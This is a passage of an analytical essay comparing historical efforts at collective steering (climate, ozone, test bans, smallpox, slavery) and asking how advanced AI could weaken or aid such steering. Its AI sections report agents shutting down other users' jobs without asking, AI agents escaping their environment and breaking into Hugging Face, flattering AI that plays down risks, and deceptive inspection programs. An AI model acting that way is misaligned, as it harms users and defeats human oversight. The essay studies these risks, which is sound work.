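Climate negotiators have tried to set a threshold, first at 2 degrees and later at 1.5. Hurlstone and colleagues point out that scientists have not identified 2 degrees as the point where danger begins, so the figure lacks the force of the exact threshold in the experiments. They also find that when the threshold is uncertain, people pledge less than they propose and give less than they pledge. *The Conditional Value of Costly Information in Collective-Risk Dilemmas* (2026) adds that misinformation can create such uncertainty. If so, a company that opposes a climate policy could weaken cooperation by making people doubt where the danger begins, even if it persuaded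 no one that warming is harmless.

### Leaving something for the next group

The players in those games were protecting their own money, whereas much of the harm from climate change will fall on people not yet born. Hauser, Rand and colleagues, in *Cooperating with the future* (2014), designed a game for that problem. Five people recruited online shared a pool of 100 units, and each could take up to 20. If together they took 50 or less, the pool refilled for the next five people, but the players gained nothing themselves by holding back. If they took more, every later group got nothing. After each group there was an 80 per cent chance that another would follow.

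About 68 per cent of players took no more than their fair share of 10 units. But if one player takes 20 and the other four take 10 each, the total is 60 instead of 50 and the pool is gone. Of the 18 pools that passed to a second group, only four were still full, and none lasted to a fourth group.

Other groups voted, with each player proposing an amount and everyone receiving the middle one of the five proposals. All 20 pools survived throughout. Simple probability explains much of the difference. If 68 per cent of people are willing to hold back, all five members of a random group will be willing only about 15 per cent of the time (0.68⁵), but a majority will be about 81 per cent of the time. Voting also made people more willing to hold back, because they knew that nobody in their group could take more than they did. The share willing to hold back rose to 88 per cent, which gives a majority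 in 99 groups out of 100.

The pools ran out much faster when the vote bound only three of the five players than when it bound all five. In simulations based on the players' choices, 84 per cent of pools lasted through 15 groups under full voting, compared with 1.5 per cent under partial voting. Hauser and colleagues compare partial voting with the Kyoto Protocol.

In *Voting Sustains Intergenerational Cooperation, Even When the Tipping Point Threshold is Ambiguous*, Balmford, Marino and Hauser (2023) repeated the experiment with 415 online players and a lower limit of 40 units. Groups preserved the pool 17 per cent of the time without voting and 88 per cent with it. The rates were similar, at 23 and 85 per cent, when players knew only that the limit lay between 30 and 50. Uncertainty mattered more in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment because it removed their players' selfish reason to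 reach a known threshold, whereas players in this experiment never had a selfish reason to hold back.

Punishment was less effective than voting. In *The effects of contemporaneous peer punishment on cooperation with the future*, Lohse and Waichman (2020) let group members punish one another and found that this only partly solved the problem.

No institution can hold a binding vote among all the world's countries. The ozone treaty's two-thirds rule comes closest, but a country that strongly objects to a decision under the treaty can still leave it.

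### From students to governments

Experimenters can change one feature of a game and leave the rest alone, so when groups fail after the threshold becomes uncertain, the uncertainty is almost certainly the cause. Historians can rarely be that sure why a treaty succeeded or failed. The experiments cannot show how large the same effect would be among governments. Hurlstone's players earned about $20 on average, and Balmford's could win a bonus of at most $1. They were also spending money the researchers had just given them, while a government that closes coal mines takes away jobs that people already have.

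Players in most of these games are identical and face the same loss, unlike countries such as Russia and Tuvalu. They also decide only for themselves. Balmford and colleagues cite evidence that cooperation can fall when players elect representatives to decide for them, which is closer to how climate conferences work. But governments can do things that students in these games cannot, such as restricting trade or paying for research that makes the problem cheaper to solve.

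The theory differs most clearly from the experiments and the historical record in assuming that players are selfish. In Hurlstone's uncertain game, it predicted that selfish groups would give about $11 in total, but the actual groups gave $101. Countries have also paid for benefits that went mostly to others, as in Britain's campaign against the slave trade and Germany's solar subsidies. Barrett's model treats each country as a single selfish player, so it cannot explain how a minority of voters could push Britain into that campaign. The model fits Kyoto better, since most governments did little that cost them much.

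A known threshold helped cooperation a great deal in the laboratory, but two of the most successful agreements in history, the 1963 test ban and the 1987 Montreal Protocol, were reached without one. The test ban did not depend on any safe level of fallout, and nobody in 1987 knew how much CFC the ozone layer could withstand.

The experiments and the historical record also differ on whether disasters make people cooperate. Repeated losses did not make Milinski and Innocenti's groups any more successful, but the Castle Bravo test, the Cuban missile crisis and the Fukushima accident all changed what governments did, though not always wisely. A player who loses £4 can only change how much they give in the next round, while people frightened by fallout could also put pressure on the governments causing it.

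## Which conditions separate success from failure

We can't rerun the 1987 Montreal Protocol negotiations without the ozone hole, or the smallpox eradication campaign that began in 1967 without freeze-dried vaccine. The closest substitute for an experiment is to compare historical cases to see which conditions go with success. The table scores eight cases on the four tests and on eight conditions that might explain the results.

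The scores are judgements, and someone else who knew the same history would change a few. "Partly" means an entry holds for some of the countries or some of the period. A leading state gains alone if it would benefit overall even with nobody sharing the cost. An end point, such as a year without smallpox, is measurable if people can tell when they have reached it.

| | Ozone | Nuclear tests in the air | Smallpox | Slave trade | All nuclear tests | Climate | Malaria | Biological weapons |
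|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Tests* | | | | | | | | |
| Aim | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Cost | yes | yes | yes | yes | partly | partly | yes | partly |
| Counterfactual | yes | yes | yes | yes | partly | partly | partly | no |
| Durability | yes | yes | yes | yes | partly | too early | partly | partly |
| *Conditions* | | | | | | | | |
| Leading state gains alone | yes | no | yes | no | no | no | no | yes |
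| Cheap substitute or tool | partly | yes | yes | no | partly | partly | partly | yes |
| Few decisive actors | yes | yes | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Verification | yes | yes | yes | partly | yes | yes | partly | no |
| Visible harm | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | partly | yes | no |
| Payments or penalties | yes | no | yes | yes | partly | partly | yes | no |
| Revisable rules | yes | no | yes | yes | no | yes | no | no |
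| Measurable end point | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | partly | yes | no |

The efforts to protect the ozone layer, end nuclear tests in the atmosphere, eradicate smallpox and abolish the slave trade meet all four criteria. Climate policy and the effort to halt all nuclear tests have achieved part of their goals. Malaria eradication missed its worldwide goal, and the ban on biological weapons did not stop the Soviet programme.

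### A counterexample for each condition

The United States stood to gain from ending smallpox even if it paid the whole international bill, but Britain led the campaign against the slave trade at a loss. In 1969 the United States gave up biological weapons unilaterally because Nixon's advisers saw an advantage in it. The Soviet Union then expanded its own programme.

Underground testing gave the superpowers a substitute for nuclear tests in the air. Britain abolished slavery without a similar substitute, since sugar grown by free workers cost more than sugar grown by slaves. Kaufmann and Pape report that protecting free-grown sugar cost British consumers more than £5 million a year from 1835 to 1846. The malaria campaign failed even though it had a cheap tool in DDT.

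Having few decisive actors can help, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient. Ending atmospheric nuclear tests took only three governments. Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade was also easier because, by the middle of the nineteenth century, nearly 80 per cent of slave voyages sailed under Brazilian or Portuguese flags, according to Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025). Yet the Baruch Plan failed in 1946 because the two governments that mattered could not agree. Smallpox was eradicated even though the campaign had to succeed in all 31 countries where the disease was endemic.

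Climate policy shows that verification is not enough. Everyone could see that Canada was far above its Kyoto limit, but nobody could make it comply. In the slave trade, verification was weak for decades. Britain negotiated treaties that let each side's warships search the other's merchant ships and set up joint courts to try captured slavers. As Kaufmann and Pape describe, slavers then switched to the flags of countries that had not signed, often the United States, which held out until 1862.

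The atmospheric chemist Susan Solomon told MIT News that environmental action succeeds when a threat is personal, perceptible and practical to deal with. She thinks people now see climate change as real and as a threat to them personally. If she is right, visible harm has not been enough to bring emissions down quickly. Visible harm did not guarantee success against malaria either, though the disease was obvious to the families who had it.

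The 1963 test ban held without payments, penalties or an easy way to revise it. An attempt in 1991 to amend it into a complete ban failed. Countries can revise their Paris pledges every five years, but the revisions don't necessarily improve them much. The malaria campaign failed even though it had more money than the smallpox campaign and its measurable goal of no cases was just as clear.

### Sunstein's comparison of Montreal and Kyoto

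One condition, national self-interest, might still matter much more than the others. Sunstein, in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), argues that it explains why the United States led on the ozone treaty but rejected the Kyoto climate treaty. He compared estimates from the time of what each treaty would bring the country.

| Treaty and who acts | US benefits ($ billion) | US costs ($ billion) | Net ($ billion) |
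|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal, all members | 3,575 | 21 | 3,554 |
| Montreal, United States alone | 1,373 | 21 | 1,352 |
| Kyoto, all members | 12 | 325 | −313 |
| Kyoto, United States alone | 0 | 325 | −325 |

The Montreal figures are in 1985 dollars and the Kyoto figures in 1990 dollars. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which produced the ozone estimates, expected that thinner ozone would cause more than five million American deaths from skin cancer by 2165, but only about 200,000 if countries halved their CFC use. The economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer, who produced the Kyoto estimates, calculated that the treaty would lower the temperature in 2100 by just 0.03°C, because it set modest limits for rich countries and none for China or India.

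Sunstein concludes that the United States followed its own material interest on both ozone and climate. The Senate voted 80 to 2 for strong action on ozone in 1987 and 95 to 0 against a climate treaty like Kyoto in 1997. He explains Europe's change of sides similarly. Britain resisted CFC cuts when its chemical company ICI exported a lot of CFCs. Kyoto required much less of Europe than it seemed to. Germany accepted a cut of 8 per cent when the collapse of East German industry had already brought its emissions 10 per cent below the 1990 level.

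The EPA's projections also show that only an international agreement could protect the ozone layer in the long run. Without controls, the world would lose 15.7 per cent of its ozone by 2050 and 50 per cent by 2100. If only the United States acted, the losses would be 10.4 and 49 per cent. With the treaty, they would be 1.9 and 1.2 per cent. Acting alone was still worth the cost to Americans because it would have delayed the losses by several decades.

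Daniel Magraw, in *The Worst of Times, or "It Wouldn't Be Cool"* (2008), doubts that cost-benefit calculations drove American climate policy. Magraw, a government official from 1992 to 2001, recalls no commonly accepted estimate of costs and benefits. Congress was hostile to regulation, and George W. Bush's government had close ties to the oil industry and disliked binding treaties. Magraw also objects to valuing the Kyoto Protocol on its own, because poorer countries had refused to accept limits until rich ones showed that they would cut emissions first. By several accounts, when one of Bush's staff asked him why he would not sign Kyoto, he said it wouldn't be cool, which is consistent with almost any explanation of the policy.

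Sunstein anticipates part of this. He claims only that senators had a rough sense of the estimates, not that they read them, and he presents the figures as perceptions rather than the truth. That makes his explanation more plausible but harder to test, because the Senate's votes are part of his evidence for what senators perceived.

### Campaigners and scientists

The sociologist Reiner Grundmann's *Ozone Histories of Convenience* (2012) replied to a newspaper article in which Sunstein credited cost-benefit analysis and Ronald Reagan with the Montreal Protocol. In Grundmann's account, scientists and officials in several agencies pushed for the treaty against White House resistance. They also had some luck, for example when the Greens entered the German parliament and European opposition weakened. His earlier paper, *The strange success of the Montreal Protocol* (1998), argued that neither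 a chemical company's search for profit nor a scientific consensus alone can explain the treaty.

Grundmann and Sunstein both rely on Benedick's history of the negotiations. Benedick called a study by the president's economic advisers "a major break" in the argument inside Reagan's government, because it found that preventing skin cancer deaths was worth far more than the controls would cost. So the calculation did matter, at least late in the argument, but it used estimates that scientists had spent years producing. A government cannot act on an interest it doesn't know it has, and Haas (1992) found in *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* that a network of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials influenced when governments regulated CFCs.

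The campaign against the slave trade is a harder case for Sunstein, because it went against the national interest. Between 1805 and 1850, Britain's share of the world's sugar fell from 55 to 15 per cent. At the peak, more than 14 per cent of the Royal Navy's fleet was on anti-slavery patrol. In Sheffield, 769 cutlers asked Parliament in 1789 to end the trade, although they expected to sell fewer knives in Africa. In 1841 a government fell over a plan to let in cheaper, slave-grown foreign sugar, after 33 of its own members of Parliament deserted it.

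Kaufmann and Pape trace this to the votes of the Protestant Dissenters, who made up about 21 per cent of the electorate after the 1832 reform. From 1835 to 1857 the two main parties were never more than 16 percentage points apart in national elections, and sometimes only 4. Ministers therefore had a strong personal reason to keep paying for a policy that made the country poorer.

Sunstein found a similar case in California. In 2006 the state passed a law to cut its emissions to their 1990 level by 2020, about a quarter below the projected level. California acting alone would not noticeably cool the planet, but many of its voters cared about climate change and the governor faced re-election. The state reached the target in 2016.

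Both cases suggest that leaders' interests explain more than national interests do. This is probably true but less informative than it appears, because almost anything an elected government does will please some voters. It is more useful to ask whether a campaign can become large or well placed enough to decide who governs. The British abolitionist campaign did, but so far few climate campaigns have.

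### Why eight cases cannot isolate causes

Sunstein warns that his two treaties are only two data points. Eight cases are only slightly better. Eight conditions that can each be present or absent have 256 possible combinations, and eight cases can cover at most about 3 per cent of them. So nobody can say, for example, what would happen in a case that had everything the ozone treaty had except visible harm.

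The cases are also not fully independent. The same governments negotiated both test bans, and the designers of the climate treaties copied the ozone treaties' sequence of a general convention first and binding limits later.

The sociologist Stanley Lieberson, in *Small N's and big conclusions*, lists four assumptions that people must make to infer causes from a few cases:

- Causes always produce their effects, rather than making them more likely.
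- Nobody has misjudged a case.
- Each outcome has only one cause.
- Causes do not change each other's effects.

All four are doubtful here. Several national smallpox campaigns succeeded only narrowly, so with slightly worse luck smallpox might be listed next to malaria in the table. If the halt to all nuclear tests counted as a full success, visible harm would no longer be a condition that every success shares, because underground tests do most of their harm out of sight. Trade limits worked in the ozone treaty partly because substitutes soon became available. Without substitutes, some countries might have stayed out and accepted the loss of trade.

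Case selection is another problem, as it is with any list of famous successes. Kaufmann and Pape chose Britain because it made the most expensive moral effort they could find. They accept that they cannot test their theory on the case they drew it from, and suggest studying efforts that governments considered and rejected, such as bombing Auschwitz.

### What survives the comparison

None of the eight conditions guarantees success, because each has at least one counterexample. For each condition, this conclusion holds as long as one counterexample is accurate.

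Verification, visible harm and a measurable end point are each at least partly present in all four successes. All three concern what people can observe, namely the damage, who is causing it and when it has stopped. The clearest failure in the table, biological weapons, has none of them.

The three conditions could still appear in all four successes by chance. About two-thirds of the 64 scores for the conditions are "yes" or "partly". If scores were assigned at random in the same proportion, three or more conditions would appear in all four successes about a quarter of the time. It is reasonable to expect an effort to be harder when people cannot observe these things, but the table alone does not justify calling any of the three necessary.

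The other five conditions look replaceable, since each is missing from at least one success. The smallpox campaign had many decisive actors, but donors supplied vaccine to countries that could not afford it. Britain had no cheap substitute for slave labour, but it had warships. The 1963 test ban had no payments or penalties, and it survived without France and China because they tested far less than the superpowers had. In each case, something made it easier to join, harder to refuse, or possible to tolerate a few holdouts.

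People created some of these conditions on purpose. Clarkson gathered evidence from sailors because few people in Britain had seen the inside of a slave ship. The scientists and doctors who collected baby teeth in St. Louis made fallout a worry for parents at home. German electricity customers paid to make solar power cheap, and the ozone treaty's trade limits gave outsiders a reason to join.

Substitutes for CFCs are a disputed example. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, challenges the idea that governments simply set a standard and companies adapted. He grants that it is partly true but treats companies' control over technology as central. The surge of patents after 1987, however, supports the idea he challenges.

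Some conditions are much harder to create. Smallpox had a rash and no animal host, and no campaign could give malaria those advantages. Seismologists learned to tell a nuclear test from an earthquake through years of research, much of it funded by governments for that purpose. More than fifty years after the Biological Weapons Convention, inspectors still have no comparable way to recognise a biological weapons laboratory.

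## How advanced AI could weaken or strengthen the capacity to steer

People who changed the course of events usually had something the powerful needed. British ministers needed the Dissenters' votes, spray-can makers needed customers, and the smallpox campaign needed tens of thousands of health workers to search for cases. Advanced AI could weaken ordinary people's leverage by doing much of the work it depends on. But it could also help with things governments have usually done badly, such as foreseeing harm and checking that rivals keep their promises.

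### Why governments and markets serve people

The best-known argument that AI would weaken steering is *Gradual Disempowerment*, in which Kulveit and colleagues do not assume that AI systems rebel or that anyone plots to take power. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people's work, spending and consent.
2. AI will become a better or cheaper substitute for people in nearly all of these roles.
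3. Competition will push companies and governments to use the substitute, even if many of them dislike where it leads.
4. Institutions that no longer need people will drift away from what people want, and people will have lost the means to pull them back.

History gives the first premise some support. Britain gave the vote to nearly all men and many women in 1918, after relying on them for four years as soldiers and munitions workers, though historians disagree about how much the war mattered. Taxes give workers leverage in a similar way. Suppose a government raises 100 units of revenue, 80 of them from wages. A strike by half the workforce costs it 40. If AI companies later supply 90 units and wages only 10, the same strike costs it 5.

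*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026), a position paper, compares that future with states that live off oil. It claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty because their governments do not need their labour. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where oil has paid for public jobs and health care. Citizens there mostly lack a say in government, which is what matters for steering. Norway found large oil fields in 1969 and remained a democracy, probably because it already had strong institutions. Its example fits the paper's advice to pass AI taxes early, before governments lose the incentive to look after their citizens.

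People might lose influence before AI replaces them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, points out that workers will probably compete first with people working alongside AI assistants. If those people win because they are faster, but their work reflects the assistants' leanings more than their own values, important work could drift from what people value while people still hold the jobs.

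Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, makes the main objection in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. People would stop earning wages, but they would still own companies and land. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to human owners, and if they earn something, governments can tax it. Owners would also decide which films and news to pay for. Davidson cannot see how the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would lose control if their AI systems gave them honest advice, since so few people should be able to reach an agreement. He guesses that everyone losing power even though AI does what its makers intend is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from AI that doesn't do what its makers intend.

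The point about ownership is a strong reply for people who own something, but the poorest half of the world's adults own about 2 per cent of its wealth. They would depend on taxes and votes, which would weaken if governments no longer needed these people. Davidson accepts this, and thinks the process could concentrate power without anyone trying to seize it. A small group of owners and officials might still be able to steer, as China's leaders could in 1958, but most of humanity would have no part in it. Davidson also seems too confident that a few leaders could agree, because disagreement between two governments was enough to sink the Baruch Plan in 1946.

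Davidson also describes a version of the argument that he finds more convincing than he expected. In it, about twenty leading AI companies in several rival blocs sell AI that flatters its users and plays down long-term risks. Customers come to think it harmless for AI systems to spend a growing share of resources on projects of their own. The people who object use AI less and start fewer companies, so their share of the economy shrinks.

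Another weakness of the scenario is that few people in it fight back. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out protest and political conflict. He expects the mere approach of powerful AI to cause upheaval. History partly supports him, since fallout and nuclear power both provoked movements that changed policy. But a movement needs some leverage over the people it opposes. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, opponents of AI will have to act while employers and governments still depend on them.

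### How long a response takes

In four earlier cases, people needed 8 to 13 years to get from a prominent warning or proposal to a binding rule or a serious budget.

| Problem | Warning or proposal | Rule or budget | First measurable effect | Aim reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone | 1974, Molina and Rowland's paper | 1987, Montreal Protocol (13 years) | About 1994, CFC-11 in the air starts to fall (7 more) | About 2066, on current projections |
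| Fallout | 1954, Castle Bravo | 1963, Partial Test Ban Treaty (9 years) | About 1965, carbon-14 in the air starts to fall (2 more) | 1980, last test in the air |
| Smallpox | 1958, Zhdanov's proposal | 1966, WHO budget vote (8 years) | About 1969, most of western and central Africa free of the disease (3 more) | 1977, last natural case |
| Climate | 1988, the UN sets up its scientific panel | 1997, Kyoto Protocol (9 years) | About 2010, small and disputed (13 more) | Not reached |

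The choice of starting dates is partly subjective. Smallpox had killed people for centuries before 1958, and the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated in 1896 that burning coal could warm the planet. Earlier dates would make the response look even slower. But most of the delay came from disagreement, which can end suddenly, and little came from drafting rules. Once Khrushchev accepted a partial test ban, negotiators finished the text within ten days, and American biologists went from a public appeal to federal guidelines in two years.

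For AI, a comparable warning might be the May 2023 statement in which hundreds of researchers and executives put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Eight to thirteen years after that would be 2031 to 2036. The European Union passed a binding AI law in 2024, but it does not limit the pace of AI research.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expect the decisive developments much earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. On 10 November they predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They mean AI that a company would rather rely on alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all office work will arrive before 2028.

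Their most important evidence comes from METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems and spent eleven weeks investigating the AI company Anthropic. According to the Chinese news site ifeng (2026), METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models on a combined set of tests had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and guessed that about 80 per cent of the extra speed now came from AI. AI alone would therefore have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one (1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.72).

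Each number in that calculation is uncertain. The speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times when METR changed its assumptions about how hard the test questions were. With the same 80 per cent share, AI's contribution would be between 1.08 and 2.5 times the old pace. METR called the 80 per cent a guess, and it removed from the public version its evidence that growth in computing power could not explain the change.

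The group's forecasts have changed considerably. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that AI was advancing at about 65 per cent of the speed in the scenario they had published a year earlier. They later raised that figure to 75 per cent. By April, Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his date for AI that can replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their original method had "huge weaknesses". Their most aggressive model that month gave less than a 4 per cent chance of a speed-up as large as the one they inferred three months later.

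The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is more cautious. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under half, and says he would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He wants plans that work whether AI comes quickly or slowly. The comparison with the earlier cases does not depend on who is right about 2027. If that forecast is five years too early, a superhuman AI researcher would arrive in 2032, near the start of the range of dates for a binding rule.

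Faster AI progress would also make rules go out of date sooner. The ozone treaty's expert panels report at least every four years. At 1.9 times the old pace, AI would advance as much in four years as it used to in 7.6.

### How AI could make a choice permanent

Bad governments have usually ended because rulers died, successors quarrelled, soldiers refused orders or a foreign army arrived. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that advanced AI could remove most of these weaknesses. AI systems do not age, and obedient machines would not mutiny. An institution run by AI could therefore pursue the same goals for millions of years if no outside power could challenge it.

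The argument depends partly on computers' ability to preserve information almost perfectly. Suppose an AI government stores its goals in three places, and each copy has a 1 per cent chance of corruption in a year. If it repairs the copies every year by majority vote, the goals change only if at least two copies are corrupted in the same year, which has a chance of about 0.03 per cent. With five copies the chance is about 0.001 per cent. Human constitutions lack this protection because each generation of judges interprets the text in its own way. An AI government could settle doubts about a text by asking a stored copy of an earlier system what its writers had meant.

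Majority voting protects against random errors but not against a mistake that all the copies share. If the builders misdescribe their goals, the system will preserve the mistake. Nobody can yet build AI that reliably keeps to its instructions under pressure, so lock-in of this kind remains a forecast. It also requires a power with no serious rival, which would meet one of Assadi's three conditions for escaping an evolutionary future.

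MacAskill's *Better Futures* essays (2025) describe other routes to lock-in, including rulers who extend their own lives and designers who give new minds fixed values. None requires a tyrant. Voters could, for good reasons, adopt a constitution that AI enforces and leave their grandchildren unable to amend it. Under such an arrangement, Belgium's parliament could not have repealed its nuclear phase-out law.

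### What AI could add to steering

Owen Cotton-Barratt and Raymond Douglas, who also helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*, think AI could push the world either way. In *The Choice Transition* they imagine a time after which deliberate steering, rather than competition or accident, determines which new forces shape the world. To bring it about, one or more powerful actors would have to see far ahead, care about the distant future and act together. They see six ways in which AI matters:

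1. It could improve foresight.
2. It could make coordination easier.
3. AI systems could themselves do some of the steering.
4. Automation could concentrate power.
5. Competition between AI systems could squeeze deliberate choice out.
6. Automated research could make all of this happen quickly.

Companies today can act on some scruples because their rivals cannot instantly expand and take their customers, and because people with consciences run those rivals too. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas worry that companies run by AI might be able to expand that quickly and might have no conscience. They also expect AI to make power easier to hold, since a ruler could manage a whole country without deputies who might betray him. Voters might welcome some concentration of power if a government became much better at finding out what they wanted.

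Better forecasts would have helped with ozone, since no model predicted the Antarctic hole. But forecasts may need to be very precise to change how people behave. In Barrett and Dannenberg's games, groups began to avoid the loss only when they knew the danger threshold almost exactly.

Cotton-Barratt and Douglas suggest that AI assistants could negotiate on behalf of people or governments and bring back drafts for approval. Two governments could also give their secrets to a pair of AI negotiators, let them look for a fair bargain and then delete them. The negotiators could only find a deal if there were terms both governments would accept. In the test-ban talks, the fewest inspections Kennedy would privately have considered were still more than Khrushchev would allow, so even perfect negotiators would have found no overlap on inspections, though they might have found something else to trade.

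AI could probably contribute more to verification. Khrushchev feared that inspectors would see how weak his forces were. An AI inspector could examine everything at a site, report only whether it had found a violation, and then erase the rest. But both sides would have to trust the software, and the programming contest that Assadi cites produced deceptive inspection programs that looked honest.

AI could change the theory most on enforcement. Barrett's treaty among all 100 countries collapses because nobody believes its members would punish a cheat. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas propose that parties could jointly empower an AI system to carry out an agreement. If nobody could call off the punishment, the threat would become credible and the treaty could hold. But a false alarm would deprive every country of the treaty's benefits for as long as the punishment lasted. An uncomfortable precedent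 is the Soviet "dead hand", a system designed to allow nuclear retaliation even if the country's leaders had been killed.

### Experiments with groups of AI agents

AI negotiators will help only if agents that act for different people can work together. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested this with five leading models. In one arrangement, a single coordinator agent handled everyone's requests. In another, each user had a separate agent, and the agents could message one another. The users shared a computing budget, a full clinic calendar, a group order or a queue for merging code, and their wishes competed but left room for compromise.

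The teams did worse than the coordinator in all four settings. When 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs, teams of Claude Opus 5 agents achieved 30 per cent of the best possible result, compared with 64 per cent for the coordinator. Teams that could not send messages achieved 7 per cent. Larger teams were more passive. Among agents based on GPT-5.6-sol, 82 per cent acted in teams of four, compared with 25 per cent in teams of sixteen.

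Some agents also shut down or shrank other users' jobs without asking. The GPT and Qwen models did this about four to seven times per run, and Opus 5 never did. Runs with this behavior usually scored higher than similar runs without it, so the total score did not show that some users were treated badly.

In the group orders, someone had nearly always sent the user's special request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent had the message in view only about half to two-thirds of the time, and it often paid before reading its messages. When the researchers blocked payment until the agent had read them, 73 per cent of previously failed Opus 5 runs honoured the request, compared with 46 per cent when they reran them without the block. In the clinic, clearer instructions raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent, well above the coordinator's 84.3 per cent.

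For the computing budget, it helped to add an agent that had no jobs of its own and directed the others, even when that agent could only give advice. This is encouraging for bodies such as the ozone panels, which advise governments but cannot command them. But no user in these experiments stood to gain much from cheating, and the researchers controlled every agent's instructions, while no one has that control over rival governments.

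A further problem is that agents built on the same model tend to make the same choice. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), 50 GPT agents chose between two roads. When they were given a routing tip with one added sentence warning that others might follow it, they crowded onto one road. The average journey rose from 64 to 95 minutes, although any agent on that road could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone. Agents from two other model families shifted the same way but did not all end up on one road. In mixed groups of 15 agents and 5 people, the agents' journeys averaged 80 minutes and the people's 44.

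Some problems of this sort have a simple remedy. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents could complete up to eight jobs if they divided their requests sensibly between resources. Groups based on the model Sol completed an average of 5.12 jobs when all nine agents received the same number in their instructions, and 7.25 when each agent received a different number. The agents' choices were almost the same in total, but they were better spread among the groups. The fishers of Alanya solved a similar problem by drawing lots.

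### Proposals for keeping the capacity to steer

One proposal is to keep decisions reversible. A government could give AI authority over a task for five years, after which the authority would lapse unless people renewed it. AI rules could copy the ozone treaty, whose members benefited from being able to revise weak initial terms. Reversal also requires people who can still do the work. A tax office that has dismissed its staff may have the legal right to end its AI contract but no practical way to do so. Keeping a trained reserve costs money every year, and competitors without one will have lower costs, so reversibility depends on a collective agreement to pay for the reserve.

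Other proposals would spread power. A tax on AI that paid everyone an income would give people a stake that does not depend on wages, and Davidson suggests that everyone could have an AI that represents their political interests. Those who hold power have more reason to agree to either idea while they still need other people. Spreading power could also make steering harder. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas point out that many separate powers must reconcile different preferences and foresee one another's moves, and Assadi's argument implies that unrestrained competition between them could leave none of them able to choose the outcome. A partial answer is to divide power under common rules that bind every holder, which is roughly what Hamilton asked New Yorkers to vote for in 1787.

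The third proposal is to take more time. The philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord have suggested a "long reflection", in which humanity first makes itself safe and then spends a long period considering what it wants before doing anything irreversible. This assumes that reflection would bring people's views closer together. MacAskill has since come to doubt this, and now puts more hope in bargains between groups that still disagree. Davidson objects instead that well-aligned AI might make better decisions than people, so refusing to hand some decisions over to it could be a grave mistake.

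Lifland and colleagues want a more immediate step, an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. That depends on verification and on the small number of companies that can build the most advanced systems. Soviet scientists used the nuclear test moratorium to prepare their next tests, which shows that a pause must also cover preparations. If an AI pause covered only the largest training runs, a company could stockpile chips and refine its methods on small models, then resume well ahead of rivals that had stopped work altogether.

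## Attempts to steer AI development so far

In the second half of 2026, AI workers, company heads, the White House and the United Nations all tried to change how companies develop AI. Most of these efforts are only weeks or months old, so any judgment of them is provisional.

### What people have proposed and promised

On 28 July, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signers at first, including chief executives and chief scientists, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", and asked the US government to support an international effort to build them. Mowshowitz, who endorsed the letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stresses that the signers wanted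 to prepare for a slowdown and were not asking for one yet.

That summer OpenAI's agents escaped their intended environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that OpenAI then paused parts of its work on new models. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no company had solved the safety problems well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

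In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown. On 30 November, his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a possible law. Companies would have to assess the risks of their models, let outsiders test them, and give resident evaluators much the same access as employees. The government could block training that looked too dangerous. Companies would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which each model helps build a better one. Amodei still calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

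Anthropic has started with a voluntary wait of 14 days. It is also delaying the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks (Parekh, 2026, *AI*). The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström thinks 14 days is absurdly little. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that six more generations of models might be enough to reach a dangerous level, and six waits of 14 days total only 84 days.

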